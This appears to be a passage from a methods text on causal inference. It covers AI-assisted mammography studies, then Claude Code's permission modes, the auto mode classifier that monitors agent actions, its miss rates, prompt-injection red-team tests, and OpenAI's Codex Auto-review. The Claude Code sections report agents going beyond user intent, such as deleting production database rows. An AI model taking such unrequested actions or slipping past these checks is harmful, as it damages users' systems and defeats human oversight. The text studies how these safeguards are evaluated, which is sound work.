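Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings they saw, and the 204 cancers are 12% of all those found in the AI group. The records do not establish Eisemann and colleagues' claim that these cancers "would have been missed otherwise", because each examination had two readers. In the public PRAIM dataset, a warning counts as accepted if either reader accepted it. The other reader may have spotted the same cancer without help, and one suspicious reading is enough for a consensus conference.

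Suppose 100 women have cancers that would trigger a warning, and each reader independently misses 30% of them. Without the AI, both readers miss only 9 (0.3 × 0.3 × 100), so they find 91. If both use the AI viewer and accept every warning, they find all 100. But at least one reader sees a warning in 51 cases (100 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 100), so counting logged warnings would attribute 51 detected cancers to them when they added only 9. In practice, readers tend to miss the same cancers, so the real discrepancy is probably smaller.

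A safeguard can also change how people work when it does not fire. Radiologists who expect a warning may read less carefully, and the warning then catches mistakes they would not otherwise have made. They may also trust the normal tags too much. In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with a normal tag and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The cancer counts are small and unadjusted, so the difference may be due to chance or to differences between the readers. But if the tags did cause radiologists to miss cancers, those cancers would not appear in a log of warnings.

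The comparison between the groups includes all these effects. It gives 1.0 extra cancer detected per 1,000 women (0.3 to 1.7), close to the 0.8 per 1,000 credited to warnings in the log. This fits the view that most of the 204 were additional. But if the true difference were at the lower limit of 0.3, the viewer's net gain would be less than half of that 0.8.

The AI also scored the control group's examinations, and the dataset records which 3,140 would have qualified for a warning. An analyst could make a more direct comparison between the cancers found in these and those found in the 3,959 from the AI group, after adjusting for the readers. This would focus on the examinations where a warning could matter, and it would count each cancer only once, no matter who found it. A company can do the same with an AI agent if it runs a safeguard's classifier silently in sessions where the safeguard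 is off.

Detecting more cancers also does not necessarily prevent harm. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. In the weighted comparison, DCIS accounts for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, with an interval from −4.3% to 21.3%. Some of the extra cases may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to determine this.

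### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The image archive made the assignment automatically after each mammogram, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but they chose it by rolling a die before each session. The software failed to analyze 342 examinations, but those women stayed in the AI group, so the analysis preserved the randomization. In PRAIM, by contrast, an examination read without the AI viewer went into the control group whatever the reason.

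| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Vara MG | Transpara |
| Readers in the AI group | Two, at least one with AI | One for most examinations, two for the 7% with the highest risk score |
| AI information | Normal tags beforehand, warnings after an unsuspicious reading | Risk scores beforehand, marks on the image at the end of the reading |
| Ages | 50–69 | 40–80 |
| Radiologists | 119 | 16 |
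| Cancers found, ratio | 1.18 (1.06–1.31) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Recalls, ratio | 0.98 (0.94–1.02) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |

For cancer detection, the two studies agree on all three measures used in RCT-DUPLICATE. Both results are significantly above 1, PRAIM's estimate lies inside the trial's interval, and the standardized difference (trial minus PRAIM) is about 0.9. For recalls, the standardized difference is about 2.1, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The Swedish procedure may explain this, because Hernström and colleagues instructed readers to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, while Vara's viewer only prompted radiologists to reconsider.

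The agreement on detection is encouraging, but the two studies estimated different effects. The AI group in MASAI, the Swedish trial, needed 44% fewer readings, so the trial measured the effect of adding AI and removing most second readers, while PRAIM kept both readers. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive, whereas most of the extra cancers in PRAIM were DCIS. PRAIM's estimate could be biased and still be close to MASAI's if the true effects of the German and Swedish systems differed.

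The German team could not have adjusted their analysis to match the trial's final figure, because their paper appeared four weeks before it. But they knew the interim result, a ratio of 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, and they were still revising their analysis in 2024. *Code & supporting documents*, the published record of their code, lists analyses added that July after peer review and a causal graph added in October.

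MASAI also reported an outcome closer to harm: interval cancers, which are not detected at screening and are diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below the trial's non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for being not much worse. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the range also includes an 18% increase.

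The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). If the AI had only found cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the increase and the decrease should be about equal. Chance could account for part of the gap, and some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later or never. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity would rise even if every extra cancer were harmless, because each one counts as a success. Comparing the groups at their next screening round would help, since cancers that the AI had merely found earlier should then be less common in the AI group.

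## What Claude Code's records say about permission modes

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits a user's files, runs commands and can reach other systems over the network. Users choose their own safeguard by setting a permission mode. In August 2026 Anthropic published evidence that one of these modes, auto mode, is at least as safe as having the user approve each action. Some of the evidence is experimental, and the rest comes from comparing the sessions of people who chose their own mode.

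### Three permission modes

Under manual approval, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and the user approves or refuses each one. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, makes that decision. In a third mode, bypassPermissions, Claude Code runs nearly everything without approval from either. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can change mode at any point in a session.

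According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't check low-risk actions such as reading files. For other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action look reasonable. A fast first check errs toward blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The agent gets the reason for a block and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

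In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic writes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had been running with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

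Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Because the date of this change is known, researchers could use it as a natural experiment. Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode on every plan.

### The planted commands

The best evidence in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

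| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the 800, the 6 and the totals of 143 and 937, and the other cells follow by subtraction. The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so a difference between users or tasks can't explain the gap. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

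It is less clear how well the study represents real work. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers who do, though people who know they are in an evaluation may also pay more attention than usual. The test may also have been easy for the classifier, which checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. A planted command probably fits badly, whereas real overreach tends to develop from the task itself. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If all 1,053 testers saw the same 20 commands, the 89% would be based on only 20 distinct tests of the classifier.

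The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the testers' decline, but the late group may also have contained more careless testers. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor planted the commands at random times. If it didn't, people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous one.

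Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one command in a thousand were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence, although people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Staged attacks

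Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

This evaluation also included bypass mode, so it compared the safeguard with no safeguard. A company can do this in a laboratory without endangering anyone's files. But in bypass mode, the average success rate of attacks on Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. That left almost nothing for auto mode to prevent, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the safeguard.

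Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the classifier missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

### Harm in real sessions

None of these tests measures how much harm auto mode prevents in actual use. For that, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10:

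- **Severity of harm:** 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.
- **Explicitness:** how clearly the user had asked for the action.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level it tested.

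The ratio of the two figures is 0.38, which is not enough to conclude that auto mode prevents about 60% of serious harm. In a target trial, Anthropic would randomly assign each session to a mode as it began, follow every session to its end and count the harm in each group. Its actual comparison differs at each of these steps, and Anthropic mentions no adjustment for the differences between the groups.

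It also gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. If each mode had 1,000 flagged sessions, the intervals would be about 4.8 to 7.8% and 1.5 to 3.3%, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If each mode had 100, the difference would be about six harmful sessions against two, which could easily be due to chance.

### How flagging could create the difference

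Whether a session is flagged depends on what happens during it, which the permission mode affects. Restricting the analysis to flagged sessions is therefore like restricting the knee surgery study to patients who replied a year later. In the following invented example, auto mode has no effect on serious harm. Each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flags every harmful one. It also flags sessions in which the classifier blocked an action, though none of the blocked actions would have done serious harm.

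| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged, with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged, without it | 937 | 2,562 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

The last two rows reproduce Anthropic's percentages with no effect at all. Auto mode looks better only because its additional flags enlarge the denominator.

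Nothing published shows that this happened. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag, or whether a blocked action can trigger one. But blocks are common enough to matter. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block.

The bias could also run the other way. Suppose both modes have the same total number of sessions, but users' refusals and complaints trigger flags, so the pipeline flags 2,000 manual sessions, 126 of them harmful, and only 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 of them harmful. The shares are still 6.3% and 2.4%, but auto mode would have only 19% as much serious harm (24 / 126), far less than the published ratio suggests.

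In general, for each mode:

P(harm) = P(flag) × P(harm | flag) / P(flag | harm)

Anthropic published only the middle term, P(harm | flag). The first term is the share of all sessions that the pipeline flags, which Anthropic could count. If the pipeline flags auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and flags the same share of harmful sessions in both modes, auto mode's apparent benefit disappears. The last term, the share of harmful sessions that the pipeline flags, is harder to estimate. Harm in an unattended session may leave fewer traces, because no user is there to object. Anthropic could estimate it by grading a random sample of unflagged sessions, though the sample would have to be large if serious harm is as rare as in the table.

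The restriction to opted-in accounts is a smaller problem. The result describes only people who share their data, and the restriction biases the comparison only if the relation between permission mode and harm differs between them and other users.

### Who used which mode

In May and June, manual approval was still the default, so auto mode users had chosen to switch. Some of them returned to manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode to verify each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, does the same before Claude sends code reviews to colleagues. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

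This is confounding by indication, as with the heart patients who received digoxin because they were sicker. The problem is especially difficult here because severity 7 is defined by damage to production systems, so a session without access to a production system can hardly reach that level.

The ratio, inverted to exceed 1, is 6.3 / 2.4 = 2.6, and its E-value is 4.7. The E-value assumes that a confounder is equally strongly related to the mode and to the harm, which need not be true. If serious harm were impossible without production access, such access could explain the ratio by being only 2.6 times as common among the manual sessions, say 26% against 10%. No published figure shows whether it was.

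Experience is another likely confounder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the work Claude does between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. If auto mode attracts experienced users, they may have prevented some of the harm that auto mode seems to prevent.

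Expertise in the task could also make auto mode look better or worse than it is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. But one prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice, and each additional action could go wrong.

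Session length could also bias the comparison. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, equal harm per session would mean less harm per action, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Long sessions may also be flagged more often for trivial reasons, which would make the comparison overstate the benefit. Anthropic does not report session lengths.

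Confounding also affects Anthropic's claim that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Anthropic does not say whether it compared the same people before and after adoption or adopters with everyone else. Busy developers have the most to gain from fewer permission prompts, so the developers who adopted auto mode may already have been shipping more.

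### What counts as manual approval

Many "manual" sessions probably involved less human review than the name suggests. Anthropic reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that many of these rules were very broad. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones, so part of the difference between the modes may come from commands that ran in manual mode without anyone reviewing them. This matters little to a company choosing a default mode, but it matters a lot when judging whether the classifier reviews commands better than people do.

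Sessions that changed mode also complicate the comparison. Suppose a session starts in auto mode, the classifier blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and the user approves something disastrous. Anthropic doesn't say which group such a session belongs to. Counting it as manual would move harm from some of the riskiest auto mode sessions into the comparison group, as the aspirin analyst did with the deaths of patients who died before their third prescription. An intention-to-treat analysis would count it as auto mode because it started there.

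Anthropic also does not give a harm rate for bypass mode, in which 25% of interactive sessions start. For people who would otherwise use no checks, the relevant comparison is between auto mode and bypass mode, and auto mode could help them even if it were no better than manual approval.

### A model as the judge of harm

Grading this many long transcripts realistically requires a model, but its mistakes may differ between the modes. Transcripts may reveal the mode to the grader, since only auto mode sessions contain the classifier's refusals. The grader must also judge whether approving a harmful command counts as asking for it, which comes up mainly under manual approval.

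The grader may also miss the same dangerous actions as the classifier. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions in each mode, and both models misclassify 20 of them as safe. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the other 80, so 20 cause harm and the grader records none. Under manual approval, users refuse 14 actions at random, so 86 cause harm and the grader records about 69. Auto mode still results in much less harm in this example, but it doesn't eliminate harm as the grader's records suggest. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or report a check against human judgment, so the size of this error is unknown.

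Anthropic has checked other classifications of this kind. In the June study of expertise, telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or modifying code. There is no equally simple record of whether a user wanted an action. Human grading may not be a reliable check either, because Anthropic notes that some sessions are too long and complex for human labels to serve as the truth.

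The February study found that its model often detected human involvement where there was none. It also shows that only companies studying their own products can analyze whole sessions. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. But when customers build agents on its API, which lets other software use its models, Anthropic cannot reliably join separate requests into sessions. An analyst would see a deletion without knowing what the user had asked for an hour earlier, or whether the database was real. Several of the riskiest groups of actions in the study appeared to be security tests.

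### Ten thousand actions, seven denials

Harm is also rare, which makes it hard to study with records of any kind. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar safeguard called Auto-review. Most Codex actions run inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do. A separate agent reviews requests to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI:

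| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |

Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the 720 requests.

As with the accepted warnings in the German screening study, an analyst can't assume that each of the seven denials prevented harm. If one of the seven denied actions would have caused serious harm, the rate of serious harm without the safeguard would be 1 in 10,000 actions. The analyst would then need a million actions without the safeguard to expect 100 seriously harmful ones.

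Trębacz and colleagues measure usability on real traffic, but they measure safety on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. On the synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's intent and 99.3% of those caused by the main kinds of prompt injection. These tests measure the share of dangerous actions a safeguard catches. To work out how much harm the safeguard prevents, a company also has to know how often agents attempt dangerous actions in real use, which synthetic cases can't show.

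### The case for auto mode, and the doubts

Despite the problems with the production comparison, Anthropic has a good argument that auto mode is the safer default for a typical user. The gap in the controlled study is so large that auto mode would still be safer under much less favorable assumptions. Suppose real users refuse 41% of dangerous commands, three times the testers' rate, and auto mode catches only 70%, the lower end of the range implied by the 52 real cases. Out of every 100 dangerous commands, 59 would get through under manual approval and 30 in auto mode.

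More autonomy could cancel this advantage if agents attempted many more dangerous actions in auto mode. But the testers let through 86% of dangerous commands, while the classifier missed 17% of the real cases. At those rates, agents in auto mode would have to attempt about five times as many dangerous commands to cause as much harm. The reported 25% rise in pull requests is confounded, but it does not suggest that activity increased that much.

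*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, lends some support to the idea that people approve too readily. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often. If these developers are also the most likely to choose auto mode, those who stay with manual approval are comparatively careful, and the production comparison may understate how much auto mode helps the people who adopt it. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey did not measure harm.

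Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny depends on the consequences of an action, the importance of the task, trust in the agent and time pressure. Testers in an artificial environment may therefore not represent people working on live systems. But they also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the user's wishes had explicit human approval.

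Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant permission prompts do not produce safe behavior and that auto mode is the better solution. He still has reservations, which he explains in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Auto mode allowed 11% of the planted commands, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

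There is little independent evidence on auto mode so far. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found harmful outcomes in 14.8% of benchmark tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. However, they used a substitute classifier model and an agent not based on Claude, so they did not test the system that Anthropic deploys.

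## A target trial for Claude Code's automatic check

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, but the comparison was not designed as a target trial. The protocol below is an invented example of what such a study could look like and does not come from Anthropic.

| Part of the protocol | The trial | The imitation in telemetry |
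|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | People who use Claude Code interactively, can choose their mode, and have started at least 10 sessions in the past 28 days, all under manual approval | The same, except for accounts that send no telemetry |
| Strategies | For 28 days, start every session in auto mode except for work on production systems, or start every session under manual approval | The same, judging production work by the commands and credentials in the session |
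| Assignment | Random, by account, with users aware of their mode | By the mode in which the account's first session of the day starts |
| Time zero | The start of the first session after randomization | The start of that first session, with a new trial every day |
| Follow-up | 28 days of sessions in any mode, then 90 days for harm from them to come to light | The same |
| Outcome | At least one action of severity 7 or more that the user did not explicitly ask for, according to graders who do not know the mode | The same, from all flagged sessions and a weighted random sample of the others |
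| Causal contrasts | Effect of assignment; effect of following the strategy for 28 days | Starting in auto mode versus manual approval; the same for accounts that keep to their strategy |
| Confounders | Balanced on average by randomization | Experience, plan, production access, type of work, permission rules, past harm and refusals, model, software version and date |
| Analysis | Difference and ratio of the two risks | The same, after weighting for the confounders |

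The trial assigns accounts rather than sessions because a user's habits and permission rules carry over from one session to the next. An account is eligible only after 28 days without starting a session in auto mode. This excludes long-standing users of auto mode, who could bias the comparison as long-standing hormone users did.

Every eligible user must be able to choose whether to use auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that an organization's administrator can remove the mode. Including members of an organization that has removed it would violate positivity, because they have no chance of using it. Eligibility also depends on the date. Anthropic offered auto mode to the Team plan first (*Auto mode for Claude Code*) and announced its arrival on the Pro plan in *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*. The published comparison used sessions from May and June, so any Pro sessions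 from early May could not have been in auto mode.

According to Anthropic, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and a separate probe scans incoming material for planted instructions. The trial would estimate the combined effect of these features and the classifier that replaces the user. The manual group could also be exposed to the classifier. In plan mode, where Claude explores a project and proposes changes before making them, the classifier reviews shell commands by default whenever auto mode is available. A strict trial would turn that setting off in the manual group.

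The exception for production systems follows Anthropic's advice to review changes to them personally. But severity 7 means damage to a live system, so a large share of the harm may come from work that both groups review by hand. The difference between the groups would then be smaller than if the auto mode group used it for everything.

As with the cancers in the statin study, one harmful session could count in twenty daily trials. The tutorial *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (Noma, 2026) recommends treating the original person as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Here the analyst would resample whole accounts with all their entries, so that one harmful session is not counted as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

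To hide the mode from the graders, the researchers would have to remove the approvals and blocks from each transcript, along with the mode label. Even then, the graders might be able to tell that a block had been removed because Claude changes course after it. To check the blinding, they could ask the graders to guess each session's mode. If the guesses are much better than chance, the graders are not blind to the mode.

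The confounders must all date from before time zero. Adjusting for the length of later sessions would remove part of auto mode's effect, because auto mode can itself lengthen sessions. As a negative control, the analyst can compare the two groups' harm in the 28 days before time zero, when both started every session under manual approval. A difference that remains after adjusting for the other variables would suggest confounding.

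The per-protocol analysis again depends on censoring and weighting. If users abandon auto mode after a near miss, such as a deletion they stopped just in time, the weights can correct for this only when the telemetry records near misses. Noma points out that a per-protocol estimate isn't necessarily closer to the truth than an intention-to-treat estimate, because the two answer different questions.

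### Immortal time in agent sessions

The daily trials prevent an error that is easy to make with agent logs. Suppose that serious harm occurs at a rate of 1 per 100 hours in either mode and ends the session. In 1,000 sessions that would otherwise last two hours, everyone starts under manual approval, and half of the users intend to switch to auto mode after an hour. An analyst groups the sessions by whether they ever switched:

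1. Of the 500 sessions that would have switched, about 5 end in harm during the first hour and never do.
2. The other 495 switch, and about 5 of them end in harm during the second hour.
3. Of the 500 sessions whose users never intended to switch, about 10 end in harm over the two hours.
4. The group that never switched therefore has 15 harmful sessions out of 505.

The risk is 1.0% in the sessions that switched and 3.0% in the rest, so auto mode appears to prevent two-thirds of the harm even though it prevents none. Dividing by hours instead of sessions gives rates of about 0.5 and 1.5 per 100 hours, which are just as misleading because the first hour of the sessions that switched is immortal time.

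Starting the comparison when users decide whether to switch fixes this. After an hour, 990 sessions are still running, and the user switches in half of them. About 5 of the 495 sessions in each group end in harm during the next hour, so the ratio is 1. The 10 harms from the first hour happened before the decision, so they count for neither group.

Splitting each session's time by mode also works in this example, giving 15 harms in about 1,490 hours of manual approval and 5 in about 490 hours of auto mode, or 1 per 100 hours in both. But this works only if the risk is constant. If the risk doubled in the second hour of every session, the same calculation would give 1.3 per 100 hours for manual approval and 2.0 for auto mode. Auto mode would look 50% more dangerous only because people use it later in the session. Starting both groups at the one-hour mark would still give a ratio of 1. If the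 strategy is to switch at any point in the first hour, every session fits both strategies at the start, and the analyst can use cloning and censoring, as in the surgery example.

Harm can cause this bias without ending a session, because a user who has just lost data may decide not to hand over more control. The analyst would make the same mistake by defining auto mode users as people who used it on at least 15 of 28 days, because someone who gives it up after a disaster in the first week cannot qualify.

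### The change of default on August 14

Even with correct timing, adjustment may not capture why people choose a mode. The change of default offers another source of variation because it applied at first only to the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise plans, API accounts and customers who use Claude through cloud providers stayed on manual approval. Many people therefore changed mode because of their plan and the date, regardless of the work they were about to do.

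Anthropic announced on August 7 that it planned to extend the default to the remaining customers "in the coming month", but it still listed them under manual approval on September 23. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code extended the new default to every plan and provider. Anthropic (2026) mentions version 2.1.290 in its changelog on October 6, so the extension probably came in late September or the first days of October. The plans therefore had different defaults for roughly six or seven weeks, long enough to follow anyone who entered by late August for the full 28 days.

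Users on the Pro, Max and Team plans who had set their own default kept it after the change unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. Defaults set by a Team administrator also stayed in place. Users who had chosen manual approval as their default probably differ from those who never set one, so they would make a poor comparison group. The analyst should count them with the rest of their plan, whatever mode they used.

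### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. With invented figures for serious harm per 100,000 accounts in 28 days, the calculation looks like this:

| | Before August 14 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team | 60 | 42 | −18 |
| Enterprise and API | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −12 |

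Harms fell by 18 where the default changed. They also fell by 6 where it stayed the same, perhaps because the agent's model had improved. Subtracting the 6 gives an estimate of 12 harms prevented by the new default, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 18.

The groups can start with different rates, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new default, harm would have changed by the same amount in both. The result depends on whether that change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Harm fell by 15% on the Enterprise and API accounts. If it would also have fallen by 15% on the other plans without the new default, their rate would have reached 51, and the default's effect would be −9 instead of −12.

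Either figure would estimate how changing the default affects everyone in those plans, including people who pinned manual approval and people who already used auto mode. Like an intention-to-treat effect, this estimate is useful to a company deciding which default to set.

### The default as an instrument

An instrumental variable affects which treatment people receive but has no other connection with the outcome. It can reveal the effect of a treatment among the people whose treatment it changes. Suppose the share of accounts using auto mode rose from 20% to 70% on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and from 15% to 25% on the others. The new default then moved 40% of accounts into auto mode (50 − 10). Dividing its effect on harm by its effect on use gives:

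−12 / 0.40 = −30 harms per 100,000 accounts

The Facebook researchers did the same when they divided an ad's effect on the whole test group by the share of users who saw it. Here the result applies to people who use whichever mode Claude Code starts in. Some of these people may approve prompts without reading them, so auto mode could help them more than it would help a careful reviewer who pins manual approval.

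Besides parallel trends, the calculation assumes that the default affects harm only through the mode and that nobody does the opposite of what the default encourages. The first time the new default starts a session in auto mode, Claude Code shows a notice that links to the documentation. If reading the notice made people more careful in every mode, part of the −12 would come from the notice, and the division would wrongly attribute it to auto mode. If the notice alarmed some existing auto mode users into leaving that mode, the last assumption would fail. Cashin and colleagues did not design their reporting checklist for instrumental variable analyses, which need to report additional information.

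### Other changes in the same months

The parallel trends assumption is harder to defend because other things changed too. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code*, an independent release tracker, lists 77 releases between June 11 and September 10. Some changes affected only one group. Anthropic (2026) describes the opening of auto mode to cloud customers in June. Ishikawa's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) covers the July 10 release, and Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) covers the week before the new default.

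| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1–5 | Cloud customers can opt in to auto mode |
| July 10 | Cloud customers no longer need to opt in; Opus 4.8 becomes the default model on AWS and Google's Vertex |
| July 24 | Early support for the Opus 5 model; internal work on the auto mode classifier |
| August 3–7 | Sessions can message each other; the limit of 200 subagents (helper agents) per session ends |
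| August 7 | Classifier calls no longer count toward usage limits on Pro, Max and Team |
| August 14 | Auto mode becomes the default on Pro, Max and Team |
| August 26 | Permission prompts for shell commands offer a switch to auto mode |
| September 1 and 4 | The classifier blocks more kinds of action by default |

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a change that alters harm equally in both groups. The July 10 release was not such a change, because cloud customers got easier access to auto mode that day and, on two platforms, a new default model. An analyst should therefore leave cloud customers out of the comparison group.

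A new model that reaches everyone can also cause bias if users on some plans adopt it sooner. In the invented table, a model that reduced harm by 20% only on the Pro, Max and Team plans would lower their rate from 60 to 48. That drop would account for the entire estimated effect of 12, even if auto mode did nothing.

The change in usage limits on August 7 may have persuaded some people to try auto mode a week early, so the analyst should leave out August 7 to 13. The offer in permission prompts mainly affects people who still use manual approval, and it may have moved some of the comparison group into auto mode. The new rules in September changed the treatment itself, so a study of these weeks would estimate the average effect of several versions of auto mode.

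The analyst can check for differing trends by pretending that the default changed earlier, say in mid-July. If an effect still appears, something other than the default moved the groups apart. But serious harm may be too rare for a few weeks of data to reveal differing trends. August holidays could also affect companies and individual subscribers differently.

Temporary interruptions of auto mode may provide a better instrument. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, and a session that starts during such an interruption can't use auto mode until it ends. Users can't plan for this, so those sessions should resemble sessions that started an hour earlier. The comparison would still be misleading if the interruption coincided with other faults, or if users responded by turning off all checks. The difference in timing between operating systems was too brief to be useful. Tech Dev Notes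 dates the version that brought the new default to macOS and Linux to August 11, and the version for Windows to August 14, the day the default changed.

### Why a company may be unable to run a holdout

Sometimes a company decides that withholding a safeguard would be unethical, or has a contract that forbids it. Emulation can help if use still varies because users choose their own settings or plans have different defaults. A randomized trial of auto mode is fairly easy to justify, since the alternative is another safeguard. Anthropic could have changed the default for randomly chosen accounts first and for the rest a month later. Everyone would still have been free to switch, and the rollout order would have been a randomized instrument.

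Emulation fails if everyone has the safeguard. In almost every configuration of Claude Code, an attempt to delete a critical location, such as the user's home directory, leads to a prompt or a refusal, so there are hardly any unprotected sessions for comparison. The company would have to use records from before the protection existed, when the models were also different, or test the protection in a laboratory.

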